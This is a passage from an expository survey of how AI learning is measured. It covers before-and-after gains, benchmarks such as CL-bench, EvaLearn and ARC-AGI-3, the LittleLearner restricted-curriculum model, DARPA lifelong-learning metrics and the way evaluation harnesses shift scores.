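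Raw gain is unfair to C, which could not have gained more than 30 points however well it learned. This is a *ceiling effect*, in which a test can't show much improvement in a system that already scores near the maximum. Dividing each gain by the room for improvement brings the two systems' results much closer together. If C had reached 90 instead of 85, its raw gain would have been only 20 points, but that would have been 67% of the points available to it, a larger share than D's.

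The choice of measure can change a real ranking too. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, reports how much models improve when the best of ten attempts counts. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% with one attempt and then gained 39.5% of the points it had missed, or about 16.1 points. Kimi K3 gained only 31.5% of the points it had missed, but its first score was at most 47.1%, so it gained at least 16.6 points. Kimi K3 therefore ranks below Claude Opus 5 by share of missed points gained but above it by total points gained. These gains come from repetition rather than teaching, but the same arithmetic applies to gains from teaching.

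Using shares creates other problems. If 15 of the 100 points are for questions that neither system can answer and the chapter doesn't cover, the real ceiling is 85. C has then gained everything it could, and D has gained 69% of what it could. Shares also treat all missing points as equally hard to gain, although C's last 30 may be for the hardest questions. They are erratic near the top of the scale, where a system that starts at 98 scores 50% if it gains one point and minus 50% if it loses one.

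All of this matters much less if every system starts near zero, because raw gain and share are then almost the same number. So before-and-after tests work best with material the systems don't already know.

### Learning a language from one book

An early test of this kind used Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea with very few speakers. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues asked language models to translate it using a grammar book. The models' training data can't have contained much Kalamang, so a good translation would have to come mainly from the book.

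Even then, a gain doesn't show which part of the material helped. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024) compared translations made with the whole book and with only parts of it. In one example, the book's translated sentences helped the model get the grammar right more than its explanations did. This is only one example, and the researchers had no Kalamang speaker among them to judge translations into the language. But a model that imitates translated sentences has learned something different from one that can apply a rule it has read, even if their scores rise equally.

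A model's ability to handle long text also affects its result. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) lists the Kalamang benchmark among tests of that ability. A model may fail because it can't learn a language from a book or because it loses track of a text that long.

### CL-bench

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench*, extend the approach to many subjects. Their benchmark has 500 bodies of teaching material, called contexts, and 1,899 tasks based on them. A context averages about 10,000 tokens, and specialists spent around 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They produced the material in three ways:

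- They invented some of it, such as a programming language or the laws and court cases of a fictional country.
- They altered real material, for example by changing historical events or scientific definitions.
- They used obscure or very recent material, such as new research findings and product manuals.

Just over half of the tasks (51.1%) come in sequences where later tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones. Dou and colleagues write that these tasks build on the standard solutions, apparently rather than the model's own answers. If so, an early mistake doesn't ruin the rest of the sequence, whereas it could in GoodAI's contest.

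With the material, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the best result among ten models, which averaged 17.2%. To check that the material was necessary, Dou and colleagues removed it from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of them. Its gain was therefore about 23 percentage points, or about 23% of the largest gain possible. They didn't publish this comparison for the other nine models, so using final scores to rank how much all ten models learned assumes that the others would also have started near zero.

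The scoring rule makes both numbers hard to interpret. An answer has to meet every criterion for its task, an average of 16.6 criteria. If a task has 16 criteria and a model has an independent 91% chance of meeting each one, it solves the task only 22% of the time. With a 75% chance for each, it solves the task 1% of the time. A model that scores 0.9% without the material could therefore, in principle, be meeting most of the criteria from prior knowledge. The true proportion was probably much lower, since criteria aren't independent and a few easy tasks could account for the 0.9%. But the test can't rule out that prior knowledge contributed substantially, and the share of criteria met in each condition would be more informative.

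One failure shows how strict the rule is. The context was the manual for an invented drone delivery system, and the user wanted to send hazardous goods in gusting wind by calling a function that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contains no such function. But its alternative plan left out the required airspace request and didn't specify the drone or the destination. The response met two of the four criteria and got no credit.

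Many failures also had little to do with learning. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers broke formatting instructions, though often alongside other errors. Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those with contexts over 32,000. Longer contexts contain more to learn and are also harder to keep track of.

Even when models can't already know the answers, they bring other knowledge to the tasks. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that only the knowledge in the context is new, and that the model supplies the reasoning. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks on applying laws and regulations, while most solved under 15% of those on invented mathematical systems. Familiarity with real regulations may have helped, although the two kinds of task differ in other ways. A model that starts with a score near zero may still have experience with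 similar problems, as Harlow's experienced monkeys did. With altered material, what a model knows about the real version can instead mislead it.

These scores are for models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about current systems. Later work has mostly tried to raise the scores. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve existing methods on CL-bench and found limited gains over giving a model the whole context. It also traced 95.5% of the specification items it examined to the task or the context, and judged only 0.4% impossible to derive from them. This is some evidence that the highest achievable score on the benchmark is close to 100%.

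The best of six models scored 0.2847 overall on *CLBench-V*, a version with images. This version includes tasks converted from public benchmarks, which may be in the models' training data, so testing without the material is even more important.

### Building a model with known limits

A gain can mean that the material taught a model something or brought out something the model already knew but hadn't used. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) argue in *LittleLearner* that these are hard to tell apart when nobody knows what the model has read. They therefore trained a 5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 88 billion tokens of text limited to what US schools teach from kindergarten to Grade 5 (about age 10 or 11).

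The text came from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and went through four filters:

1. **Vocabulary.** The researchers used ratings of the age at which people typically learn each word. They discarded a document if more than 5% of its words were above the level of a 12-year-old.
2. **Grade level.** Gemini labeled a sample of documents by grade, and two smaller classifiers learned from the labels. The cheaper one went first, and the other, which cost about 50 times as much to run, checked what was left.
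3. **Notation.** A search for symbols removed documents with exponents, roots, algebraic equations and the like.
4. **Telltale terms.** The researchers compared how often each term appeared in harder and in elementary documents, then removed documents with terms that were much more typical of the harder ones.

The researchers filtered the documents in stages because having Gemini label all 6.95 billion would have cost about $46 million. The filters were strict. One removed a news article about children who get Lego stuck up their noses, which also quoted pediatricians. The researchers even built the model's tokenizer from the filtered text alone.

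To check the boundary, they ran the filters on 460 passages from textbooks and recommended reading. About 35% of the elementary passages got through, and none of the harder ones did. In a separate collection, 2.48% of 6,000 passages for older students got through, but only three of these contained ideas the researchers considered clearly too advanced. One of the three was about fractions, which is strange because the researchers class adding fractions as elementary elsewhere in the paper.

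They also searched the final text for 126 more advanced phrases, such as "kinetic energy" and "Pythagorean theorem", and found at least one in 0.09% of passages. If those passages are of average length, they contain nearly 80 million tokens in total. A passing mention of kinetic energy teaches very little physics, so the model's exposure to advanced topics was low but not zero.

The researchers then compared LittleLearner with a control model of the same size and design that they trained on unfiltered text. As text got more difficult, LittleLearner became steadily worse at predicting it, while the control's performance changed much less. On science questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, LittleLearner did much worse on topics beyond Grade 5 than on simpler ones, while the control did about equally well on both. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, LittleLearner answered that it is "a cat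 with two faces". But it also described DNA as instructions for how we will look, so it had picked up some advanced ideas in a simple form.

In mathematics, the boundary was gradual. LittleLearner did about as well as the control on some Grade 6 problems that need only arithmetic from earlier grades, and fell further behind after that. It was also better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, although children learn to divide by one-digit numbers first. CurLL's map of prerequisites also comes from school standards, so its order of skills may not suit language models either.

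### What LittleLearner could learn

Li and colleagues tried three ways of getting LittleLearner past its boundary. They first trained versions with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on the same text. The larger versions were better at elementary mathematics and somewhat better at Grades 6 and 7, but no better at Grade 8. The smallest version beat the control model of the same size on elementary problems, probably because it didn't have to use its limited capacity for advanced topics.

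Next, they trained the 5-billion-parameter model further on example answers, and then with reinforcement learning, in which it attempted problems and training strengthened whatever led to correct answers. Both LittleLearner and the control improved on elementary problems. On harder problems, the control improved considerably but LittleLearner improved only modestly, even when its reinforcement learning used the same unfiltered problems as the control's.

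A before-and-after test alone can't provide this kind of result. If Li and colleagues had tested only the control, its gain on harder problems would have looked like learning from practice. LittleLearner's much smaller gain suggests that the control relied largely on what it had already read. The control may also have learned more from the practice because it already knew the prerequisites.

However, the experiment was not a thorough attempt to teach LittleLearner advanced mathematics. The example answers totaled about 46 million tokens, or 0.05% as much text as the original training, and LittleLearner's examples were all elementary. During reinforcement learning, the researchers repeatedly narrowed the problems to those the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This filtering makes sense because there is nothing to strengthen when a model never succeeds, but it also removed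 the problems furthest beyond LittleLearner's knowledge.

Finally, they tried teaching it through the prompt, which is closest to what CL-bench does. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved with different kinds of examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Elementary problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 6.0 |
| Solutions in ordinary sentences | 36.8 | 5.9 |
| Solutions as bare equations | 17.0 | 1.6 |
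| Answers only | 9.2 | 0.2 |

The examples changed how LittleLearner wrote but didn't help it solve harder problems. Bare equations, for instance, made its answers much shorter. It's unclear how much the examples could have taught it about those harder problems, because the paper's appendix describes handwritten solutions only for elementary topics. The researchers also tried step-by-step explanations, including one of how to divide 3,432 by 12, but these made no difference.

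Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model this small may be worse than a frontier model at learning from a prompt. LittleLearner's failure therefore doesn't show that language models in general can't learn beyond what they were trained on.

### Limiting the amount of text instead

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition started in 2023, limits the amount of text a model trains on but not the topics. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), one track allows fewer than 10 million words and another fewer than 100 million, while current models typically train on trillions. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues point out in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. The winning entries in the round they describe outperformed models trained on trillions of words.

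BabyLM limits training text to 100 million words, so a better result must come from a better way of learning rather than more text. But it doesn't limit what a model can learn about, and the text may include advanced ideas. LittleLearner stays close to a child's subjects, but it trained on several hundred times as much text as BabyLM allows, so its speed of learning isn't comparable with a child's. Li and colleagues say explicitly that LittleLearner isn't a model of a child.

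A cutoff date for training text can also limit a model's prior knowledge. Li and colleagues mention a model with 13 billion parameters that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English text from before 1931. That text can't describe later discoveries, but it may include the most advanced science of its time.

### What this control costs

Training LittleLearner took 100 hours on eight Nvidia B200 chips, which a university laboratory can afford. Changing the range of grades its training text covers would take more work than changing a test, though. *LittleCurriculum Filter*, the documentation for the filtering software, says that a different range requires retraining the classifiers. Researchers would then have to filter the text again and train a new model.

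None of this can be done to a finished frontier model, which has already been trained on trillions of words. A company could train a new model of the same size on elementary text, but 88 billion tokens is very little for a model that large, and the result would show how the new model learns, not how the company's product does. Outsiders can still test the product by comparing its answers with and without new material, as Dou and colleagues did with GPT-5.1.

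## How is learning scored over a sequence of tasks?

A before-and-after test produces only two scores, but a sequence of tasks produces one at every step, so it can also show how fast a system improved and whether the improvement lasted. To compare systems, researchers have to reduce these scores to a few summary numbers, and which system looks like the better learner can depend on the numbers they choose.

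### Reading a learning curve

Suppose two systems attempt seven equally difficult tasks, each scored out of 100:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Task 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System E | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 72 | 73 | 63.6 |
| System F | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 90 | 54.3 |

Researchers can take several measures from these curves:

- **Starting level.** E starts at 50 and F at 10.
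- **Slope.** A straight line fitted to the scores rises by about 4 points per task for E and 14 for F.
- **Practice needed to reach a threshold.** E reaches 60 on task 3 and F on task 4. But F reaches 75 on task 5, and E never does.
- **Final level.** F ends at 90 and E at 73.
- **Average**, or the area under the curve. E is ahead by about 9 points.

The result also depends on where the sequence stops. If it had stopped after four tasks, E would have had the higher final level too. If both systems stayed at their task 7 scores, F's average would overtake E's after four more tasks. The average suits someone who needs a system for only a few tasks, because early failures matter as much to them as late ones. The final level matters more if the system will go on to do thousands of tasks.

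*Forward transfer* usually means the benefit of earlier tasks for a later one, but *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) uses the term for the average score before any practice on a task. That score also reflects whatever the system knew before the sequence began.

### DARPA's learning and evaluation blocks

In 2018, the US military research agency DARPA started a program called Lifelong Learning Machines. Its five research groups built systems that learned several tasks in a row, such as driving simulated vehicles or fighting battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program compared these systems.

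A system first takes a test on every task. It then practices one task in a *learning block* and takes all the tests again in an *evaluation block*. The blocks alternate until the sequence ends. The system can't learn during the tests, so frequent testing doesn't give it extra practice. For comparison, researchers also train a separate *single-task expert* on each task.

Here are hypothetical scores for a system that learns to drive a car and then a motorcycle:

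| Evaluation | Car | Motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 20 | 10 |
| After learning the car | 80 | 15 |
| After learning the motorcycle | 72 | 60 |

Three of the program's five measures use only these tests:

- *Forward transfer* is the score on a task the system hasn't practiced yet, after it learns another one, divided by the score before. Learning the car gives 15 / 10 = 1.5 for the motorcycle.
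- *Backward transfer* is the same ratio for a task the system has already practiced. Learning the motorcycle gives 72 / 80 = 0.9 for the car.
- *Performance maintenance*, or retention, is the average difference between later scores on a task and the score right after the system last practiced it. For the car, it is 72 − 80 = −8.

Backward transfer and retention differ more in longer sequences. If learning a third task lowered the car score from 72 to 66, backward transfer for that step would be 66 / 72, or 0.92, which looks like a small loss. Retention would compare 66 with the original 80.

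The other two measures compare the system with the single-task expert:

Relative performance = sum of the system's scores during practice / sum of the expert's scores over the same amount of practice

Sample efficiency = (system's peak score / expert's peak score) × (expert's practice to peak / system's practice to peak)

Suppose the system peaks at 60 on the motorcycle after 200 practice runs, while the expert peaks at 75 after 400. The system's sample efficiency is (60/75) × (400/200) = 1.6, which suggests it is the better learner. But if it averages 45 points over 400 runs and the expert averages 50, its relative performance is only 0.9. A relative performance above 1 can come from faster learning, a higher final level or both, as *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022) explains.

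### What the DARPA measures revealed

A group led by the University of Pennsylvania compared two ways of learning to classify objects. The first learned quickly but forgot a lot, with a sample efficiency of 3.40 and a retention score of −20.81. The second scored 1.61 and −0.44. The group continued with the second method, which learned more slowly but forgot less.

The faster method had a forward transfer of exactly 1, which means no transfer. Forward transfer measures whether a system has a head start on a task before practicing it, but this method was designed to adapt quickly once practice begins, so forward transfer alone would not have shown its main strength.

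Another group suspected that its driving system was protecting poor early solutions too strongly, and weakened the part that protects old knowledge. Average retention improved from −2.73 to 0.26, though this was only borderline significant, and relative performance rose from 1.57 to 2.07. The group's suspicion would explain both improvements. Sample efficiency fell from 7.07 to 3.23.

Across 18 versions of the systems, 13 showed significant forward transfer, but only three showed significant backward transfer, meaning that they improved on their earlier tasks. Backward transfer is a demanding standard because a system with perfect retention and no further improvement would score zero. The correlation was only 0.33 between retention and backward transfer and 0.36 between relative performance and sample efficiency, although Baker and colleagues had expected some of the measures to be nearly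 redundant. Neither measure in either pair can therefore replace the other.

Ratios can exaggerate transfer when scores are low. A four-point improvement from 1 to 5 gives a transfer ratio of 5, while one from 40 to 44 gives 1.1. The driving system's forward transfer of about 10 may therefore reflect its low starting scores as much as what it learned. The researchers also offer a *contrast*, which is the difference between two scores divided by their sum. It gives 0.67 and 0.05 for the same examples and still works if one score is zero. They report ratios because these are easier to interpret, but the pseudocode in their appendix uses contrasts. Readers need to know which measure a result uses, because no transfer is 1 as a ratio and 0 as a contrast.

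The order of tasks matters too. *Simple Lifelong Learning Machines* (2020) notes that if no task repeats, the first task can benefit from the others only through backward transfer, and the last only through forward transfer. The DARPA program therefore varied the order between runs. Baker and colleagues recommend at least 11 runs and say even this is probably too few.

The researchers had to give up on *performance recovery*, the measure closest to Harlow's discovery. It was supposed to show whether a system relearned old tasks faster and faster over its lifetime. They counted how much practice the system needed to regain its earlier level after each drop, then fitted a line to those counts. But measuring a change in the speed of learning takes much cleaner data than measuring learning itself. Some systems never regained their earlier level, and noise in the scores made it hard to tell when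 others had.

### EvaLearn: seven problems with feedback

*EvaLearn* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on sequences of related problems. It has 648 problems arranged in 182 sequences of seven, so each problem appears in about two sequences on average. The six types of task are summarizing, classifying, extracting information, logic, mathematics and working out the order of steps. A typical logic sequence consists of sliding-tile puzzles with different grids, symbols and starting positions.

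Before each new problem, the model sees the earlier problems, its own answers and detailed feedback on them. GPT-4o provides the feedback by checking each answer against criteria that people wrote for that problem. People who checked its verdicts found them over 95% accurate for every type of task. The researchers also give the model each problem on its own.

Five measures summarize the results. Suppose a model gets problems 2, 4, 5 and 6 of a sequence right and the others wrong:

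- Its *accuracy* is 4/7, or 57%.
- Its *first correct answer* comes at position 2.
- Its *longest streak* is 3.
- Its *accuracy after warm-up*, if the first three problems don't count, is 3/4, or 75%.
- The *slope* comes from all 182 sequences together. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's accuracy at each of the seven positions.

The table compares accuracy on isolated problems with accuracy in the sequences:

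| Model | Isolated (%) | In sequence (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3 | 64.8 | +10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.4 | 35.6 | +7.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 31.2 | 37.4 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.8 | 25.5 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 32.7 | +0.1 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 31.3 | 31.2 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.5 | 41.5 | −2.0 |
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 57.1 | 51.6 | −5.5 |
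| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7 | 46.4 | −9.3 |

*EvaLearn* counts five models that benefited from solving problems in sequence and four that declined, but some of these changes are only 0.1 points, which is too small to mean anything. The best model depends on the measure. Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro did best on isolated problems, o3-mini had the highest accuracy in sequence and the largest gain, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the steepest slope, at 2.08 points per problem. DeepSeek-R1 was still more accurate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in sequence, although its accuracy fell and Claude's rose.

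Seven of the nine models improved in mathematics, and seven got worse at summarizing. The researchers suggest that feedback can identify a faulty step in a calculation, whereas good summaries depend more on abilities the models already have. More than half of the sequences are about logic, so the overall figures mostly reflect performance on logic tasks. DeepSeek-R1's overall decline, for example, is largely due to a 12-point drop in logic.

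Gain and slope can have opposite signs. Suppose a model solves 50% of isolated problems. In the sequences, it also solves 50% at position 1, but drops to 30% at position 2, when the history first appears. It then improves by 4 points per problem, reaching 50% at position 7. Its slope is positive, at about 1.4 points per problem, but its gain is negative because its average accuracy is only 41%. The model got better at using the history, or at ignoring it, but would still have done better without it. The slope can also mislead if later problems are easier or harder than earlier ones. Subtracting the model's isolated accuracy on the same problems at each position would correct for this.

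The position of the first correct answer is a poor measure of learning because it mainly reflects how good the model already is. The best average among the nine models was o3-mini's, at 1.57. A model with the same accuracy on each type of task, but whose chance of success stayed constant from problem 1 to problem 7 because it learned nothing, would average 1.58.

All nine models date from early 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current models. More recently, GPT-5.4 had a positive average gain on Snorkel AI's Continual Learning Bench, which is evidence that a language model can benefit from a sequence of tasks, though the tasks there are different.

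### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a slope or a gain. Its score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), compares the number of moves a system needs on each level with the number that people needed on their first try. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* describes the current calculation:

1. **Level score** = (human baseline / system's moves)², up to a maximum of 1.15. A level the system doesn't complete scores 0.
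2. **Game score** = the weighted average of the level scores, where level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. It can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight.
3. **Total score** = the average of all game scores.

Suppose a system completes four levels of a five-level game:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | System's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
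| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 7.03 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 46.9%. The limit for completing four levels is 10/15, or 66.7%, and doesn't affect the result.

The same play would score higher under other reasonable measures. The system completed 80% of the levels, and on those levels people needed 74% as many moves as it did. Its score would be 57.8% without the weights and 54% without the squaring.

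*ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason for each part of the formula:

- **Scoring each level separately** keeps long levels from dominating. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 moves and level 1 fewer than five, so a 10% difference on level 6 would outweigh everything that happened on level 1.
- **Squaring** penalizes inefficiency more heavily. A system that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25% instead of 50%.
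- **Weighting** reduces the influence of the early levels, which a system may complete by luck.
- **The maximum level score** limits the effect of shortcuts. A system that finds a 2-move trick on a 20-move level would otherwise score 100 on that level, where a typical person scores 1.
- **The limit on the game score** prevents a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others.

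The formula strongly favors efficiency over completion. A system that finished all five levels in the example with twice as many moves as people would score 25%, below the 46.9% of the system that failed the last level. A system that was equally efficient on every level could use at most about 1.46 times as many moves as people to match the 46.9% score.

ARC Prize also stops a system that uses five times the human baseline on a level, because full tests of some models cost tens of thousands of dollars. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a system stopped on one level can't reach the later ones. A system that would need six times the baseline on level 2 and match people on the other four levels would score 87% without the cutoff and 6.7% with it. The effect is negligible only if systems that struggle on one level would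 also have done badly on the following ones.

### What 100% means

The human baseline for each level is the *upper median* of the people who completed it. If four people did, the baseline is the third-fastest. Until April 2026, ARC Prize used the second-fastest person and limited level scores to 1. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make that baseline impossible to reach. A player could also beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%. ARC Prize estimated that changing these rules raised scores by about half a percentage point. Squaring and weighting were added on March 9, according to the release notes on PyPI's *arc agi* (2026) page, so scores the software calculated before then aren't comparable with current ones.

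The pseudonymous commenter momom2 points out in *momom2's shortform* that people score 100% by definition. A typical player could still score lower, because people who gave up on a level don't count toward its baseline. Even those who finish would probably average less than 100%. Someone who needs half the baseline on a level scores 115%, and someone who needs twice the baseline scores 25%. A player who did each of these equally often would average about 70%, ignoring the weights.

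An AI system can also score 100% without matching people on every level, although ARC Prize describes a score of 100% as meaning that it did. If a system earns the maximum of 1.15 on each of the first four levels of the example, it can take 47 moves on level 5, where people need 40, and still get 100% for the game.

The paper's version of the formula would allow even more. The paper says that level scores go up to 115%, but its formula applies that limit before squaring, so a level can score up to 1.15², or about 132%. The system in the last example could then take 67 moves on level 5. The documentation's formula squares first and then caps the result at 115%. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula as the documentation. This appears to be the rule in use, and the paper's version looks like a mistake. The difference matters only for systems that beat the human baseline.

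The paper also sets the number of levels to five, although its design rules require at least six. The documentation uses five levels only as an example. The formula works for any number of levels, but the number affects how much each level counts. The last level carries 33% of the total weight with five levels, 29% with six and 18% with ten. If the game in the worked example had a sixth level that the system never reached, the system's score would fall from 46.9% to 33.5%.

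A result from *Schema* shows how scoring levels separately affects strong systems. Schema is software that has a language model write a simulation of each game and plan its moves in it. With Claude Fable 5, it completed all 25 public games, using fewer moves than the human baseline in each and 57% as many overall. It got the maximum score in only 19 games, because in the other six it used too many moves on some levels and couldn't fully make up for that on others. Its RHAE was 99.2%. A system that used 90% as many moves as people on every level would have scored 100%.

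### What move counts leave out

RHAE counts only moves that affect the game. Between moves, a system can reason, use tools and retry its calculations without limit. *ARC-AGI-3* names data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly, and uses the number of moves to measure all four. The number of moves is a reasonable measure of data and risk, since each move can reveal something about the game or lose a life, but it indicates almost nothing about computation.

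On level 3 of ls20, for example, Schema searched 795 different situations in its simulation and found a 15-move route to the goal, and only those 15 moves counted. The search program that Rudakov and colleagues ran on the preview games explored by making real moves, so RHAE would have penalized it heavily for the same kind of search.

There is some justification for leaving out computation. Searching a simulation helps only if the simulation is accurate, and a system has to make real moves to discover the rules. People also think before they move, and their thinking isn't counted either. Chollet's formula for intelligence has no term for computation, but it measures experience by the amount of relevant information. RHAE counts every move equally, whether it reveals a new rule or bumps into a wall the player already knew about.

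ARC Prize reports the cost of each run next to its score, so readers can see whether one system cost much more than another to get the same result. Cost can also show learning that move counts miss. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. Runs with Schema cost more on the early levels than runs without it, but less on each of levels 9 to 14. Overall, Schema reduced the cost per completed level from about $4.00 to $3.40. The researchers think the model was reusing rules it had worked out earlier.

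The DARPA program left computation out of its main measures as well, but Baker and colleagues roughly estimated it for early versions of the systems. A unit of experience took between 1.27 and 2.53 times as long to process when a system was learning several tasks as when it was learning one. These figures include the time spent running the simulated worlds, so they don't show how much of the extra time went into learning.

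## Why does the same model get very different scores on the same curriculum?

To play ARC-AGI-3, a language model needs a *harness*, which is software that shows the model each grid, carries out its moves and determines how much of the earlier play the model can see. A harness may also supply tools or advice. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games, although neither harness explained the games.

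### The scores in 2026

Scores also depend on the set of games. Besides the 25 public games, ARC-AGI-3 has 55 fully private ones for a competition and 55 *semi-private* ones. ARC Prize uses the semi-private games to test companies' models over the internet, and the table shows ARC Prize's results on them for general-purpose models.

| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.5 |
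| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Standard | 49.8 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Provider Adapter | 97.5 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2 |

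Opus 4.6 was the best of four models at launch, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives Sol's score, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Opus 5's. By November 18, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. The newest figures, which ARC Prize released on December 4, are in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz had reported 79% for Fable 5.2 in November. ARC Prize scores a single run of each test, so a difference of two points may mean little.

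The best score rose from 0.5% to 100% in eight months, partly because the harness changed. News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### What the official harness made models forget

A curriculum can test accumulated learning only if the system can keep what it learns. If a player discovers on level 1 that a certain tile turns the key but has forgotten this by level 4, then level 4 tests whether the player can rediscover it while also handling everything new.

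In July, OpenAI investigated why Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to two features of the official harness. One was that it deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

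The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 grids. The six people who reached level 4 of ls20 in the comparison described earlier took between 50 and 85 moves to complete it. If a model played at their pace, the harness would have dropped the start of the level before the model finished it, and the three earlier levels well before that. The model could keep a lesson only by writing it in a reply and copying it into a newer reply before the harness dropped the old one.

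OpenAI built a harness that keeps the model's private reasoning and, when a conversation gets too long, replaces the older part with a summary (*compaction*). On the public games, the two changes together raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to about a sixth. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, Sol completed all six levels. OpenAI published no score for either change alone, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

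A score of 38.3% is also closer to average human performance than the nominal human score of 100% suggests. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records of the human tests that the average tester scored 48%.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, and it tested only one model on public games. Its 38.3% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, which The Decoder sets beside it, because Opus 5 played the semi-private games. It isn't clear which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description better than the policy's.

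The memory problem also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributes the two models' poor results to bad theories. GPT-5.5 had good ideas but didn't commit to them. In one game it noticed the crucial mirror effect, then went on to consider whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. We would expect the same from a player that lost its train of thought after every move. Forgetting doesn't explain Opus 4.7's behavior so easily, because it settled on a wrong theory and stuck with it.

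The official harness may also have treated the two companies' models differently. According to The Decoder, the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize used an older interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

### The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The *Standard harness* gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, these are the two features from OpenAI's July analysis. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and the other, compaction, shortens long conversations.

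ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games for six settings of how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
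| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

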